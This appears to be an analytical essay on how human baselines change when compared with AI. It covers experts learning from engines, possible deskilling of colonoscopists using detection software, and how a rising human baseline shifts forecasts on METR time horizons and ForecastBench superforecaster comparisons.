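All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. Excluding the first grandmaster, the change is from 13 to 19 out of 40, which could easily be luck. No control group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between, so the second set may simply have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned what kind of answer to expect, since someone who has just seen a dozen strange quiet moves will look for another one. The score counts agreement with AlphaZero, so it can't show whether these players would win more games.

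The experiment makes it plausible that the best humans can pick up an idea from a machine after a few examples, but it isn't strong evidence about how much they can gain. The researchers propose letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. The experience of Go professionals suggests that this would help.

### Do doctors get worse when AI helps them?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well doctors do this is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations that find at least one. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In 44 randomised trials, the rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

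*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares how often doctors found adenomas without AI before and after they began working with it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study covers 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of patients examined without AI in the three months afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

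If AI caused this, it is deskilling in the strict sense, because experienced people fell below their own earlier level. In an eye-tracking study that both Zhou and later researchers cite, doctors moved their eyes over less of the screen when the software was running. Doctors who get used to waiting for the marker may search less actively without it, which could explain the decline. But that would be a change of habit rather than a loss of ability, and habits can recover quickly.

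There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole fall. Every centre introduced AI, so anything else that lowered detection that winter could be mistaken for deskilling. The later patients were somewhat younger and more often men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The centres were also much busier, and tired or hurried doctors find less. The number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 after. Zhou notes that the study does not report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI may have influenced the findings.

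The Hospitalist reports that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. Chance is a simpler explanation, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a larger test. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one. This study measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, which differs slightly from the Polish study's measure.

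The seven less experienced doctors found such growths in 31.9% of patients before they had the software, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% after it was removed. The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% may not be a lasting gain, because the three doctors with the lowest detection rates in the first phase each did 25 examinations or fewer in the last. After adjusting for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a growth were almost the same in the last phase as in the first (an odds ratio of 1.03, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 1.34). For the six experienced doctors the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's ratio, which also adjusts for patients' age and sex, was 0.69. Both Norwegian intervals lie above 0.69, which is evidence against a lasting loss that large but not against a smaller one. The comparison is rough, because the Norwegian ratios don't adjust for differences between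 patients. The less experienced doctors' later patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences are associated with more detected growths, so they could hide a loss.

The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people work without AI again. The Norwegian study also counted only growths of at least 5 millimetres. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, so the growths they missed were probably small, and the Norwegian study could have overlooked the same decline. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with the software than without it. Perhaps they had paid little attention to it and so had not come to rely on it.

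The comparison has a different problem for the less experienced doctors, because added practice could hide a loss from relying on AI. By the last phase they had about a year and a half more practice than in the first, which should have improved their skill anyway.

A third study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. Okumura and colleagues followed a Japanese group for three years and found that detection without AI held steady after the software arrived. Doctors who already had high rates even improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring, though Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years for many reasons. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning it is worth following up but proves little by itself. That seems right. A large,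 permanent loss of skill looks unlikely on present evidence, though a modest, temporary loss of attention is quite possible.

### What predicts a gain or a loss?

The controlled studies show more about how to avoid losing skill than about how to gain it. The more thoughtful programmers and the students who used the guarded mathematics tutor did only as well as people without AI. The chess-club experiment and the grandmaster study had no comparison group without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites one exception, in which AI trainers helped people learn a strategic board game. But the strongest evidence that AI has raised unaided skill still comes from professional Go, where players were not randomly assigned to use engines.

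With that in mind, these are the conditions that seem to decide the direction of the effect:

| Condition that favours learning | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The learner can't get the answer before trying | Tested | Random assignment of the answer button in the chess-club experiment |
| The AI gives hints instead of answers | Tested, with a complication | School mathematics, where the tutor also had correct solutions |
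| The problem is hard but within reach | Inferred | Chess-club players chose when to ask for help |
| The learner asks for explanations | Inferred | Programmers chose how to use the assistant |
| The learner reviews mistakes more than successes | Inferred, and doubtful | The Lichess result disappears after correction for motivation |
| The learner can question the machine about their own decisions | Inferred | The timing of improvement in Go |
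| The learner keeps working without AI part of the time | Unclear | Polish doctors did nearly half their examinations without AI and still found less |

The first condition is the best supported, and it fits the findings of other studies, including research on older technology. *When the Scaffold Stays On* describes two large trials in Chinese classrooms in which unstructured smartphone use lowered performance and teacher-guided use of the same phones raised it. So it makes little sense to ask whether AI helps or harms learning without saying who controls the help.

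We can be less sure that these results apply to experts. Some suggest that being skilled doesn't protect people. In the chess-club experiment, advanced players came to overuse the button, as beginners did, although players who had been more committed to chess beforehand lost less. More than half of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study had at least seven years' experience, and people without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. But these experienced programmers were new to Trio, so the result shows how AI affects experts when they learn something new, which they do often. It can't show that experts lose what they already know.

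An experiment with practising patent lawyers points in the other direction. David Autor and colleagues gave some of the lawyers AI for three months, which improved the documents they drafted with it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* reports that in a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers in this group did better than colleagues who had not had it. This may be because senior lawyers can get feedback from each AI draft by comparing it with their own idea of a good one, while junior lawyers have less to compare it with. That explanation is a guess, but it would also account for stronger players on Lichess learning more from each review.

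Experts also differ in whether they ever have to work without AI. Engines are banned in Go tournaments, so professionals who relied on an engine at home instead of thinking for themselves would lose the next one. Doctors, lawyers and programmers mostly face no such test. They and their colleagues can use AI every day, and nobody needs to find out what they could do without it. The gains in Go are therefore probably a poor guide to those professions, even though their members are just as expert.

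## How much does a moving baseline change a forecast crossover date?

Letting the human baseline rise instead of holding it flat usually changes the forecast wait until the crossover by only a few percent, because a machine that is catching up with people tends to improve much faster than they do. In chess, human progress lengthened the wait by about 5%. The effect is larger when the machine improves slowly, when scores are near their maximum, or when people improve suddenly just before the machine would have passed them. Forecasts about AI at work often measure AI by how long a task takes a person. In those forecasts, the choice of which people to use as the baseline can shift the date by a year or more, far more than those people's improvement is likely to shift it.

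### The formula

Suppose a machine scores *G* points below the human baseline and gains *m* points a year. Against a frozen baseline, the crossover comes after

G / m

years. If people gain *h* points a year, the gap shrinks by only *m* − *h* points a year, and the crossover comes after

G / (m − h)

years. Dividing the second wait by the first gives the factor by which human progress lengthens it:

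1 / (1 − h/m).

The gap has dropped out, so the percentage depends only on how fast people improve compared with the machine.

| Human progress as a share of machine progress | Factor | A ten-year wait becomes |
|---|---|---|
| −25% (people get worse) | 0.80 | 8 years |
| 5% | 1.05 | 10.5 years |
| 10% | 1.11 | 11.1 years |
| 25% | 1.33 | 13.3 years |
| 50% | 2 | 20 years |
| 90% | 10 | 100 years |

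If people improve as fast as the machine, the crossover never comes.

Overlooking two points a year of human progress moves the crossover date as much as overestimating the machine's progress by the same amount. Hardly anyone can predict a machine's rate of improvement to within 5%, so in most fields studying the machine will improve a forecast more than studying the people.

### Chess and Go

AI Impacts measures the progress of chess programs from 1957, when the first complete program played at a rating of about 800, the level of a human beginner, to 2006, when an engine called Rybka reached 2902 and passed the human record. Programs gained 2,102 points in those 49 years, or about 43 a year. The human record rose from Garry Kasparov's 2851 in 1999 to Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014, or about 2 points a year, which is about 5% of the programs' rate. At these rates, a program 500 points below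 the record would reach it in 11.7 years if the record stood still and 12.2 years if it kept rising, a difference of about seven months.

These inputs are rough. The rating of 800 comes from a graph in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which gives no source for it. AI Impacts also found an unsourced graph showing a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. Using that starting point raises the human correction only from 5% to 6%, with machines gaining 34 points a year, so the weak early data make little difference here.

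The human and machine ratings come from different pools of players, which is a more serious problem. Rybka's 2902 is from a Swedish list for chess computers. If that list rated computers 100 points too high, the true crossover came 2.3 years later, which is four times the effect of human progress over a 500-point gap. Ratings also don't measure improvement that all players share. If the best players really improved by 10 points a year, the wait to close a 500-point gap would grow to 15.2 years, and the correction for human progress would no longer be negligible.

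It made no difference which year's human record a forecaster used, because Rybka's rating was above both the 1999 record and the record as of 2020. The definition of winning mattered much more. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, nine years before Rybka, although AI Impacts points out that winning one match doesn't prove Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first Go program to 1968, better-than-beginner play to 1987 at the latest, and superhuman play to 2017, so programs took more than thirty years to cross the human range. Grace doesn't treat AlphaGo's victory over Ke Jie in May 2017 as proof of superhuman play, for the same reason as with Deep Blue. The evidence is instead that AlphaGo's successor beat the May version in 89 of 100 games that October. If the May version could win more than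 11% of its games against Ke, the successor should win more than half of its own. This assumes that playing strengths add up as they do in the Elo system, which is reasonable for a rough date.

The Go programs were also improving quickly by then. The successor gained about 360 rating points on the May version in about five months, a rate of about 870 points a year. If professionals had been gaining 50 points a year at the time, the programs would have taken only 6% longer to pass them. Professionals actually improved little before 2016, and most of their measured gains came after the programs had passed them. A forecaster who assumed that humans would stay at their 2015 level would have predicted the crossover date no less accurately, but by 2020 would have overestimated the programs' lead in the opening.

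### When the correction is large

When machine progress is slow, a moving baseline can delay the crossover by years. If an AI system gains two points a year on a diagnostic test and the specialists gain one, a ten-point gap takes ten years to close, instead of the five it would take if the specialists didn't improve. A small error in either rate also changes the forecast by years. If the specialists gain one and a half points a year, the gap takes twenty years to close.

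The same effect can occur when scores approach a test's maximum, even if the AI improved quickly at first. Suppose an AI halves its error rate every year. On a hard test it scores 20% and people score 60%, so it catches up when its error rate has fallen from 80% to 40%, which takes a year. If people improve to 65% in the meantime, the AI needs about ten more weeks. On an easier test the AI scores 80% and people score 90%, and catching up again takes a year. But if people improve to 95%, the AI has to halve its error rate a second time, which takes another year. Forecasters who extend a straight line through percentage scores will miss this difference in delay.

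A sudden human improvement before the crossover delays it by a fixed amount, regardless of when the improvement happens. At the historical speed of chess programs, a 100-point jump in the human record would have added 2.3 years. That delay hardly matters if the crossover was expected in twenty years, but it would make a forecast of next month badly wrong. Humans can make such jumps without help from machines, as Tetris players did when they learned a faster way to press a button.

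A jump in human performance after AI first takes the lead can't change the date of that first crossover, though it could put people back ahead for a while. The date when AI first beats people can therefore differ from the date when people lose the lead for good. A first win also depends more on luck, because AI developers test many systems and only one needs a lucky result.

### Learning from a machine that is already ahead

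The formula treats human progress as independent of the machine, but Go professionals improved by studying programs that could beat them. A simple model can illustrate the effect of this dependence, though researchers have not measured the model's main number.

Suppose that once the machine is ahead, people improve each year by a fraction *k* of the gap between them. The gap then grows by *m* points a year from the machine's progress and shrinks by *k* times its own size from human learning. While the gap is small, people learn little and it widens. As it widens they have more to learn, until the two effects balance at a gap of

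m / k.

If the machine gains 40 points a year and *k* is 0.2, the gap reaches 36 points after one year, 126 after five and 173 after ten. It eventually levels off at 200 points, with people improving as fast as the machine. If the machine stops improving, the gap halves about every three and a half years. If the machine's yearly gain doubles every three years, the gap eventually does too.

None of this changes the crossover date, because in the model people start learning only after the machine has passed them. This is a simplification, since a weaker program can still point out a missed tactic, but it is a fair one because the first home chess computers mostly helped players they could beat.

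The model fits Go openings quite well. Choi and colleagues found that before 2017, professionals' opening moves fell 2.47 percentage points short of the engine's best moves, and their figures imply a shortfall of about 1.2 points by the end of 2019. The same engine evaluated all the moves, so this is the case in which the machine stops improving, and the smaller shortfall implies a *k* of about 0.25. Later in the game, where professionals hardly improved, *k* must be close to zero.

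Chess gives a much lower figure. According to AI Impacts, the best engine on the Swedish list had reached 3558 by July 2020, a further gain of 47 points a year since 2006. The human record rose by 31 points in the same fourteen years, and the gap grew from 51 points to 676. Those numbers imply a *k* of about 0.006, which means the gap would settle at more than 7,000 points. Rating lists miss shared improvement, so the true *k* is probably higher. But even if the best players really gained 100 points in that period, the gap would settle at more than 2,000, and a human would almost never win or draw.

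Learning from machines could therefore let people keep up in some skills but not in others. Go players can study openings at home because every game starts from the same empty board. In chess, much of an engine's lead comes from calculating millions of positions, which people can't learn to do. A more realistic model would divide the gap into a part that people can close by learning and a part that they can't.

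### When the measure is human time

Many current forecasts use METR's time horizon, which measures AI ability in hours of skilled human work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) chose a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, as the threshold to forecast. They reasoned that new employees become useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job as a person does.

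Here people set the units of measurement as well as the target. If people become *s* times faster at every task, a task that used to take them 167 hours takes only 167/*s*. The tasks that now take 167 hours are those that used to take 167 × *s*, and an AI has to manage those to reach the threshold. Since horizons grow by doubling, that requires

log2(s)

extra doublings. If people become twice as fast, the AI needs one more doubling. If they become four times as fast, it needs two.

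*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that the current doubling time is about 3.6 months and that the longest horizons of public models are up to 27 hours. At that rate, going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings, or about nine and a half months, which puts the crossover in September 2027. The table shows how that date changes if the human times are set by faster people than the ones METR used.

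| Speed of the people who set the baseline | Extra doublings | Delay | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0 | none | September 2027 |
| 10% faster | 0.14 | 2 weeks | September 2027 |
| 2 times faster | 1 | 3.6 months | December 2027 |
| 5 times faster | 2.3 | 8 months | May 2028 |
| 18 times faster | 4.2 | 15 months | December 2028 |

If every engineer became 10% faster in a year, which would be a good year's improvement, the crossover date would be delayed by two weeks. Ordinary human learning therefore has little effect on the date. This calculation assumes that the trend holds and doesn't predict that it will.

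The last two rows show real differences between groups of people. Kwa and colleagues gave several problems from one of METR's own software projects to the outside contractors who normally set its human times, and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained the project. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem, a missing file that broke a plotting program, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The maintainers already knew where to look, though they weren't necessarily better programmers. AI performance matched what the contractors' times predicted and was worse than the maintainers' times predicted. The date when AI could replace a company's experienced staff is therefore likely to be later than the usual graph gives, perhaps by a year, though this rests on only a handful of problems.

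Changes in the rate of AI progress have mattered even more. In March 2025 the doubling time was about seven months, and Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029. The faster trend brings that forward by nearly two years, and people would have to become about sixty times faster to cancel the shift. The trend also depends on the choice of test tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The range of dates widens further if each doubling comes sooner than the last. METR notes that a single assumption about this in the AI Futures model can move the arrival of the first fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

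The log2(*s*) rule assumes that each doubling of human time adds about the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. An AI could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the threshold were in the 2-to-30-minute range, a human speed-up would barely delay the crossover. The rule is more plausible for a threshold of 167 hours, but few tasks of that length exist to test it on.

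The rule also assumes that people speed up equally on short and long tasks. If they speed up more on long ones, the doubling time itself changes. ErnestScribbler raises a similar concern about the existing data, that the measured doubling time could be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks. METR hasn't released the information needed to check this.

### AI assistance as a moving baseline

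People might become twice as fast within a year with AI assistance, but probably not without it. In the trial of Claude Fable 5 against the older Opus 4.6, people with the newer model worked 1.8 times as fast, equivalent to 0.85 doublings, or three months. METR assigned the models at random, so differences between the people are unlikely to explain much of the result. The trial was a small pilot with a single task, making a program that fine-tunes an AI model run faster, so the result may not apply to other work.

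If assistance keeps improving, the delay keeps growing, and the first formula applies again with doublings in place of points. Both Claude models date from 2026, so assisted people could plausibly double their speed every year on tasks like this one. AI horizons double 3.3 times a year, so human progress would be 30% as fast as AI progress. The wait for a one-month horizon would then grow by 43%, from nine and a half months to thirteen and a half. That adds only four months, but the delay would be much longer if AI improved more slowly. If AI horizons doubled every seven months, the same human progress would multiply the wait by 2.4.

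It therefore matters whether the people who set METR's human times had AI help. METR says people generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, which implies no AI assistant, but the rules varied between parts of the test. More than half of the 170 tasks in the original set came from HCAST, a collection of software problems. For these, Kwa and colleagues report that METR recorded participants' screens and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. Another seven tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning problems for which people had AI tools. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the human scores.

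RE-Bench also differs from the usual measurement because it fixes the human time at about eight hours and compares scores. An AI passes if it matches the human average. Giving the humans a better assistant would therefore raise the score that an AI working alone has to reach. The assistants of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so that score would probably be higher if METR repeated the human tests with current tools. One of the RE-Bench problems is to speed up a fine-tuning program, which is very similar to the task in the Claude trial.

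Only seven of the 170 tasks came from RE-Bench, but they strongly affect the results for the longest tasks. The original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and only six of those had human baselines. Because RE-Bench problems are long, they probably made up most or all of those six. The measured human baseline was therefore mostly unaided for short tasks and mostly assisted for long ones.

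In the January 2026 version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Most human times in the November version are also estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). An estimate can be classed as unaided or assisted only if the person making it says which tools the imagined worker had. Engineers who use AI every day may also find it increasingly hard to judge how long a job would take without it, and if they underestimate that time, AI horizons will look shorter than they are. Publishing two human times for each task, one with AI help and one without, would solve this but roughly double the cost.

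METR's horizon is the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, regardless of how often people succeed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead proposes using the longest tasks on which an AI succeeds at least as often as METR's contractors did. On that measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months on METR's measure over the same period, and AI would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. Because success rates fall with task length for both people and AI, a small improvement in the AI can greatly increase the task length at which it matches people.

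A forecast about human level should take human failures into account, as the proposal does, but these particular failures are poor evidence. Kwa and colleagues calculate that the contractors' own 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours a task. They explain that the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task. Using this horizon as the baseline therefore puts the crossover too early. OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already passed it in 2025, and few people would accept that as the date when AI overtook software professionals.

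### Writing the human side into a question

Forecasters rarely state whether the humans they compare with AI may use AI themselves. Kwa and colleagues take their one-month threshold from Richard Ngo, who in 2023 defined a "1-month AGI" as an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable humans who have a month of working time for the task. The definition doesn't cover which tools those humans may use. This made little difference in 2023, when AI assistants couldn't do much of a month-long project. Today the test is quite different depending on whether the humans have AI assistance, and outperforming assisted humans gets harder with every new model.

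In games, the crossover date also depends on the rules set for the machine. Korzekwa (2020) says AI reached the top of the human range in the video game StarCraft in 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional. But AlphaStar compares less well with people if it isn't allowed to give commands faster than a human can. MaNa also seems to have ranked only 13th on that year's world championship circuit, so the win didn't show that AlphaStar could beat the best player in the world. A forecaster asked in 2015 when AI would "beat humans at StarCraft" could have defended several dates.

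Here is a badly worded question of the same kind:

> Will AI outperform human software engineers by the end of 2028?

The question doesn't specify which engineers, how reliable the AI has to be, or what kind of work it has to do, so two people could agree on everything about AI and still give opposite answers. At the current doubling time, the gap between contractors and maintainers moves the crossover date by 8 to 15 months. In 2025, horizons were four to six times shorter if the AI had to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, which adds another 7 to 9 months. The kind of work matters even more. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. Faisal reports a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam, based on figures from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that puts horizons on those companies' real work 33 to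 41 times below what METR's graph would suggest. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would take a year and a half, or longer if AI improves more slowly on real work, as Naam believes.

A better question settles these points in advance:

> Will an AI system working alone have a significantly higher average score than professional software engineers on 40 new tasks from real company projects, in a test held before 1 January 2029? Two engineers with at least five years' experience, who have not seen the project before, attempt each task. They work under supervision for up to eight hours, without AI, and their pay depends on their score. The AI attempts the same tasks within three months of the engineers. Graders do not know whose work they are marking. If nobody publishes such a test, the question is void.

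The engineers are supervised because some people use AI even when told not to, and they are paid because METR's contractors had a reason to give up. The three-month limit keeps the baseline current. It is stricter than necessary for unaided engineers, who won't change much in a year, but it adds little work because the organisers have to recruit people for the new tasks anyway. Specifying the average score also prevents a later argument about whether the AI had to beat the typical engineer or the best one.

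A second question could use the same wording but allow the engineers to use any AI system released at least six months before the test. It would measure whether an engineer with a slightly older AI can still do something that a newer AI can't do alone. That may be the more useful comparison for an employer, and the answer could easily differ. The date limits matter much more in this version, because a single new model can change what assisted engineers achieve in eight hours. The organisers should record which systems people used and how much they spent on them.

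The void clause keeps forecasts of AI performance from turning into forecasts of whether anyone will pay for the test. Forty tasks with two engineers each take 640 hours of skilled work, and adding the assisted version brings that to 1,280. If the question resolved to "no" whenever nobody ran the test, a forecaster who was certain that AI would win might still sensibly answer 30%, because they doubted that anyone would pay the engineers.

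## What goes wrong when the human baseline is measured once and frozen?

A frozen baseline is inaccurate if people change after the test or if the test measured them badly. The best-documented case is forecasting, where AI systems now score about the same as a group of top human forecasters who took their test in 2024. There is no evidence that such forecasters have improved much since then, but the 2024 test was small and left out parts of how they normally work. A separate series of tournaments tests skilled people again each season on the same questions as the AI systems, and there is almost no gap between the two groups there either.

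### How ForecastBench compares people with AI

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from political and economic experts, and these proved barely better than chance. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock later identified a small group with unusually accurate records and called them *superforecasters*. Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters.

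The benchmark relies on the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome:

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In March 2026 the Institute began converting average scores into a *Brier Index*,

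100 × (1 − √Brier score),

which is 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for always answering 50%.

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes a test that gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. A program generates 250 *dataset questions* from public statistics. One example asks whether the Philippines will have more riots over a coming month than its recent average. The other 250 are *market questions* from prediction platforms, where people bet or post probabilities on events such as a human landing on Mars by 2030. The overall score weights both kinds equally.

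The superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports that they beat the best AI model of the time on a set of 200 questions (p < 0.001). The Institute has used their median forecast as its expert baseline ever since.

### Linking questions from different years

The newest AI systems and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions, so the Institute has to estimate how hard each set of questions was. It uses a different method for each of the two kinds of question.

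For market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the market price implies an 80% chance and the event happens, the market scores 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% scores 0.01, so the adjusted score is −0.03. It then compares how far the superforecasters beat the markets of 2024 with how far an AI beats the markets of 2026. If markets have become more accurate, perhaps because traders now use AI, the AI has the harder task. The frozen human baseline therefore depends on a second human baseline, the market, which can change.

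Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute estimates their difficulty using AI models that answered questions in several rounds. Suppose one model scores 0.10 on the 2024 questions and 0.14 on the 2025 questions. The 2025 questions then look 0.04 harder. If the superforecasters scored 0.08 in 2024 and a new model scores 0.11 in 2025, the adjustment lowers the new model's score to 0.07 and puts it ahead. But the first model's knowledge was a year older by 2025. If that caused half of its decline, the questions were only 0.02 harder, the new model's adjusted score should be 0.09, and the superforecasters are still ahead.

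When it estimates difficulty, the Institute reduces this error by leaving out models more than a year past the end of their training data. It therefore has to link 2024 to 2026 through several models in turn, and each link adds uncertainty.

### From a human lead to probable parity

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, where lower is better. The best AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a straight line through them reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that by January the superforecasters' lead had shrunk to 0.017, but the projected date had not changed.

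Both updates projected earlier dates for each kind of question than for the two combined. The January update projected June 2026 for dataset questions and August for market questions. These dates are consistent with the later combined date because different AI systems can lead on each kind, while the overall score requires one system to be good at both.

Other forecasts gave much later dates. In a survey that the Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many respondents thought an early AI win would mean little, because the human score was frozen and many questions favoured whoever could process the most data.

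Some researchers had already claimed parity with superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported results on ForecastBench that were statistically indistinguishable from theirs. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, treats them as inconclusive and recommends tests on events that haven't happened yet. When a system "forecasts" a past event, its search tool may find an article written after the outcome.

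On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that AI had probably matched superforecasters. The blogger Scott Alexander had just made a stronger claim in a post titled *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares the leading entries with the superforecasters, under the null hypothesis that they are equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for a system from the company Cassi, about 0.15 for two from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The data therefore can't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either, since a small or noisy sample would also produce high p-values.

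The Forecasting Research Institute warned that the link to 2024 becomes less reliable with time, that scores may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Cassi's system became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In October Harford reported overall index scores of 68.9 for the superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, and 62.8 for members of the public. A person who gave every correct answer a probability of 68.9% would match the superforecasters' score, so neither the superforecasters nor the AI systems are close to perfect foresight.

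Oddly, the superforecasters' published score has fallen although their forecasts are fixed. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with public code, explains why. To turn an adjusted market score into an index, the Institute first adds back the average difficulty of all market questions so far:

100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + average market Brier score)).

The superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions is −0.0173. In August 2026, when the average market Brier score was 0.0769, that gave them an index of 75.6. In April, when the average was about a quarter lower, the same forecasts had an index of 80.3. Comparing Cassi's August index of 76.6 with the human figure from April would put the AI 3.7 points behind, when it was one point ahead of the human figure for August.

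That one-point lead is also very uncertain. The superforecasters' score is based on the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved. Dominus gives 95% intervals of −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters and −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi, whose score is −0.0220. If the two errors are independent, Cassi could be anywhere from 0.029 ahead to 0.020 behind. A deficit of 0.020 would be as large as the human lead over GPT-4.5 in October 2025.

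### Good Judgment's objections

The strongest criticism came from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and businesses. It would lose business if clients decided AI was just as good, though the AI companies on the leaderboard would benefit.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Institute compared improving AI systems with a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters faced many questions under severe time pressure, and that about eight of them answered each question. A basic client project uses at least sixteen, who revise their forecasts as news arrives and have colleagues check their reasoning for flaws. Good Judgment also cites randomised trials in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals.

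This is a fair description of the test's weaknesses, but nobody has measured how much those weaknesses matter on these questions. If teamwork and updating had improved the superforecasters' Brier score by 0.01, AI systems would have matched them about seven and a half months later, at the rate of AI progress the Institute estimated in 2025. AI systems would also benefit from updating, since a company can rerun its system every hour at little cost.

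A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* on the Effective Altruism Forum complained of the opposite bias, because the benchmark compared one AI model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. That was a good point about GPT-4.5, but it applies less to Cassi, whose system combines the forecasts of several models.

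Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Its clients ask about new situations with little data, while ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A better human baseline wouldn't fix this mismatch. A government learns little from parity on these questions about whether AI or human forecasters would better predict a coup. AI developers have also had two years to study the templates behind the dataset questions, whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time in 2024.

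Another complaint, from a superforecaster in the February survey, is that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. Early results have been unstable. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions, but three had fallen back below them by mid-April. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. That many are harder to explain by luck, but they aren't 17 independent successes, because the entries answer many of the same questions and some come from the same developer.

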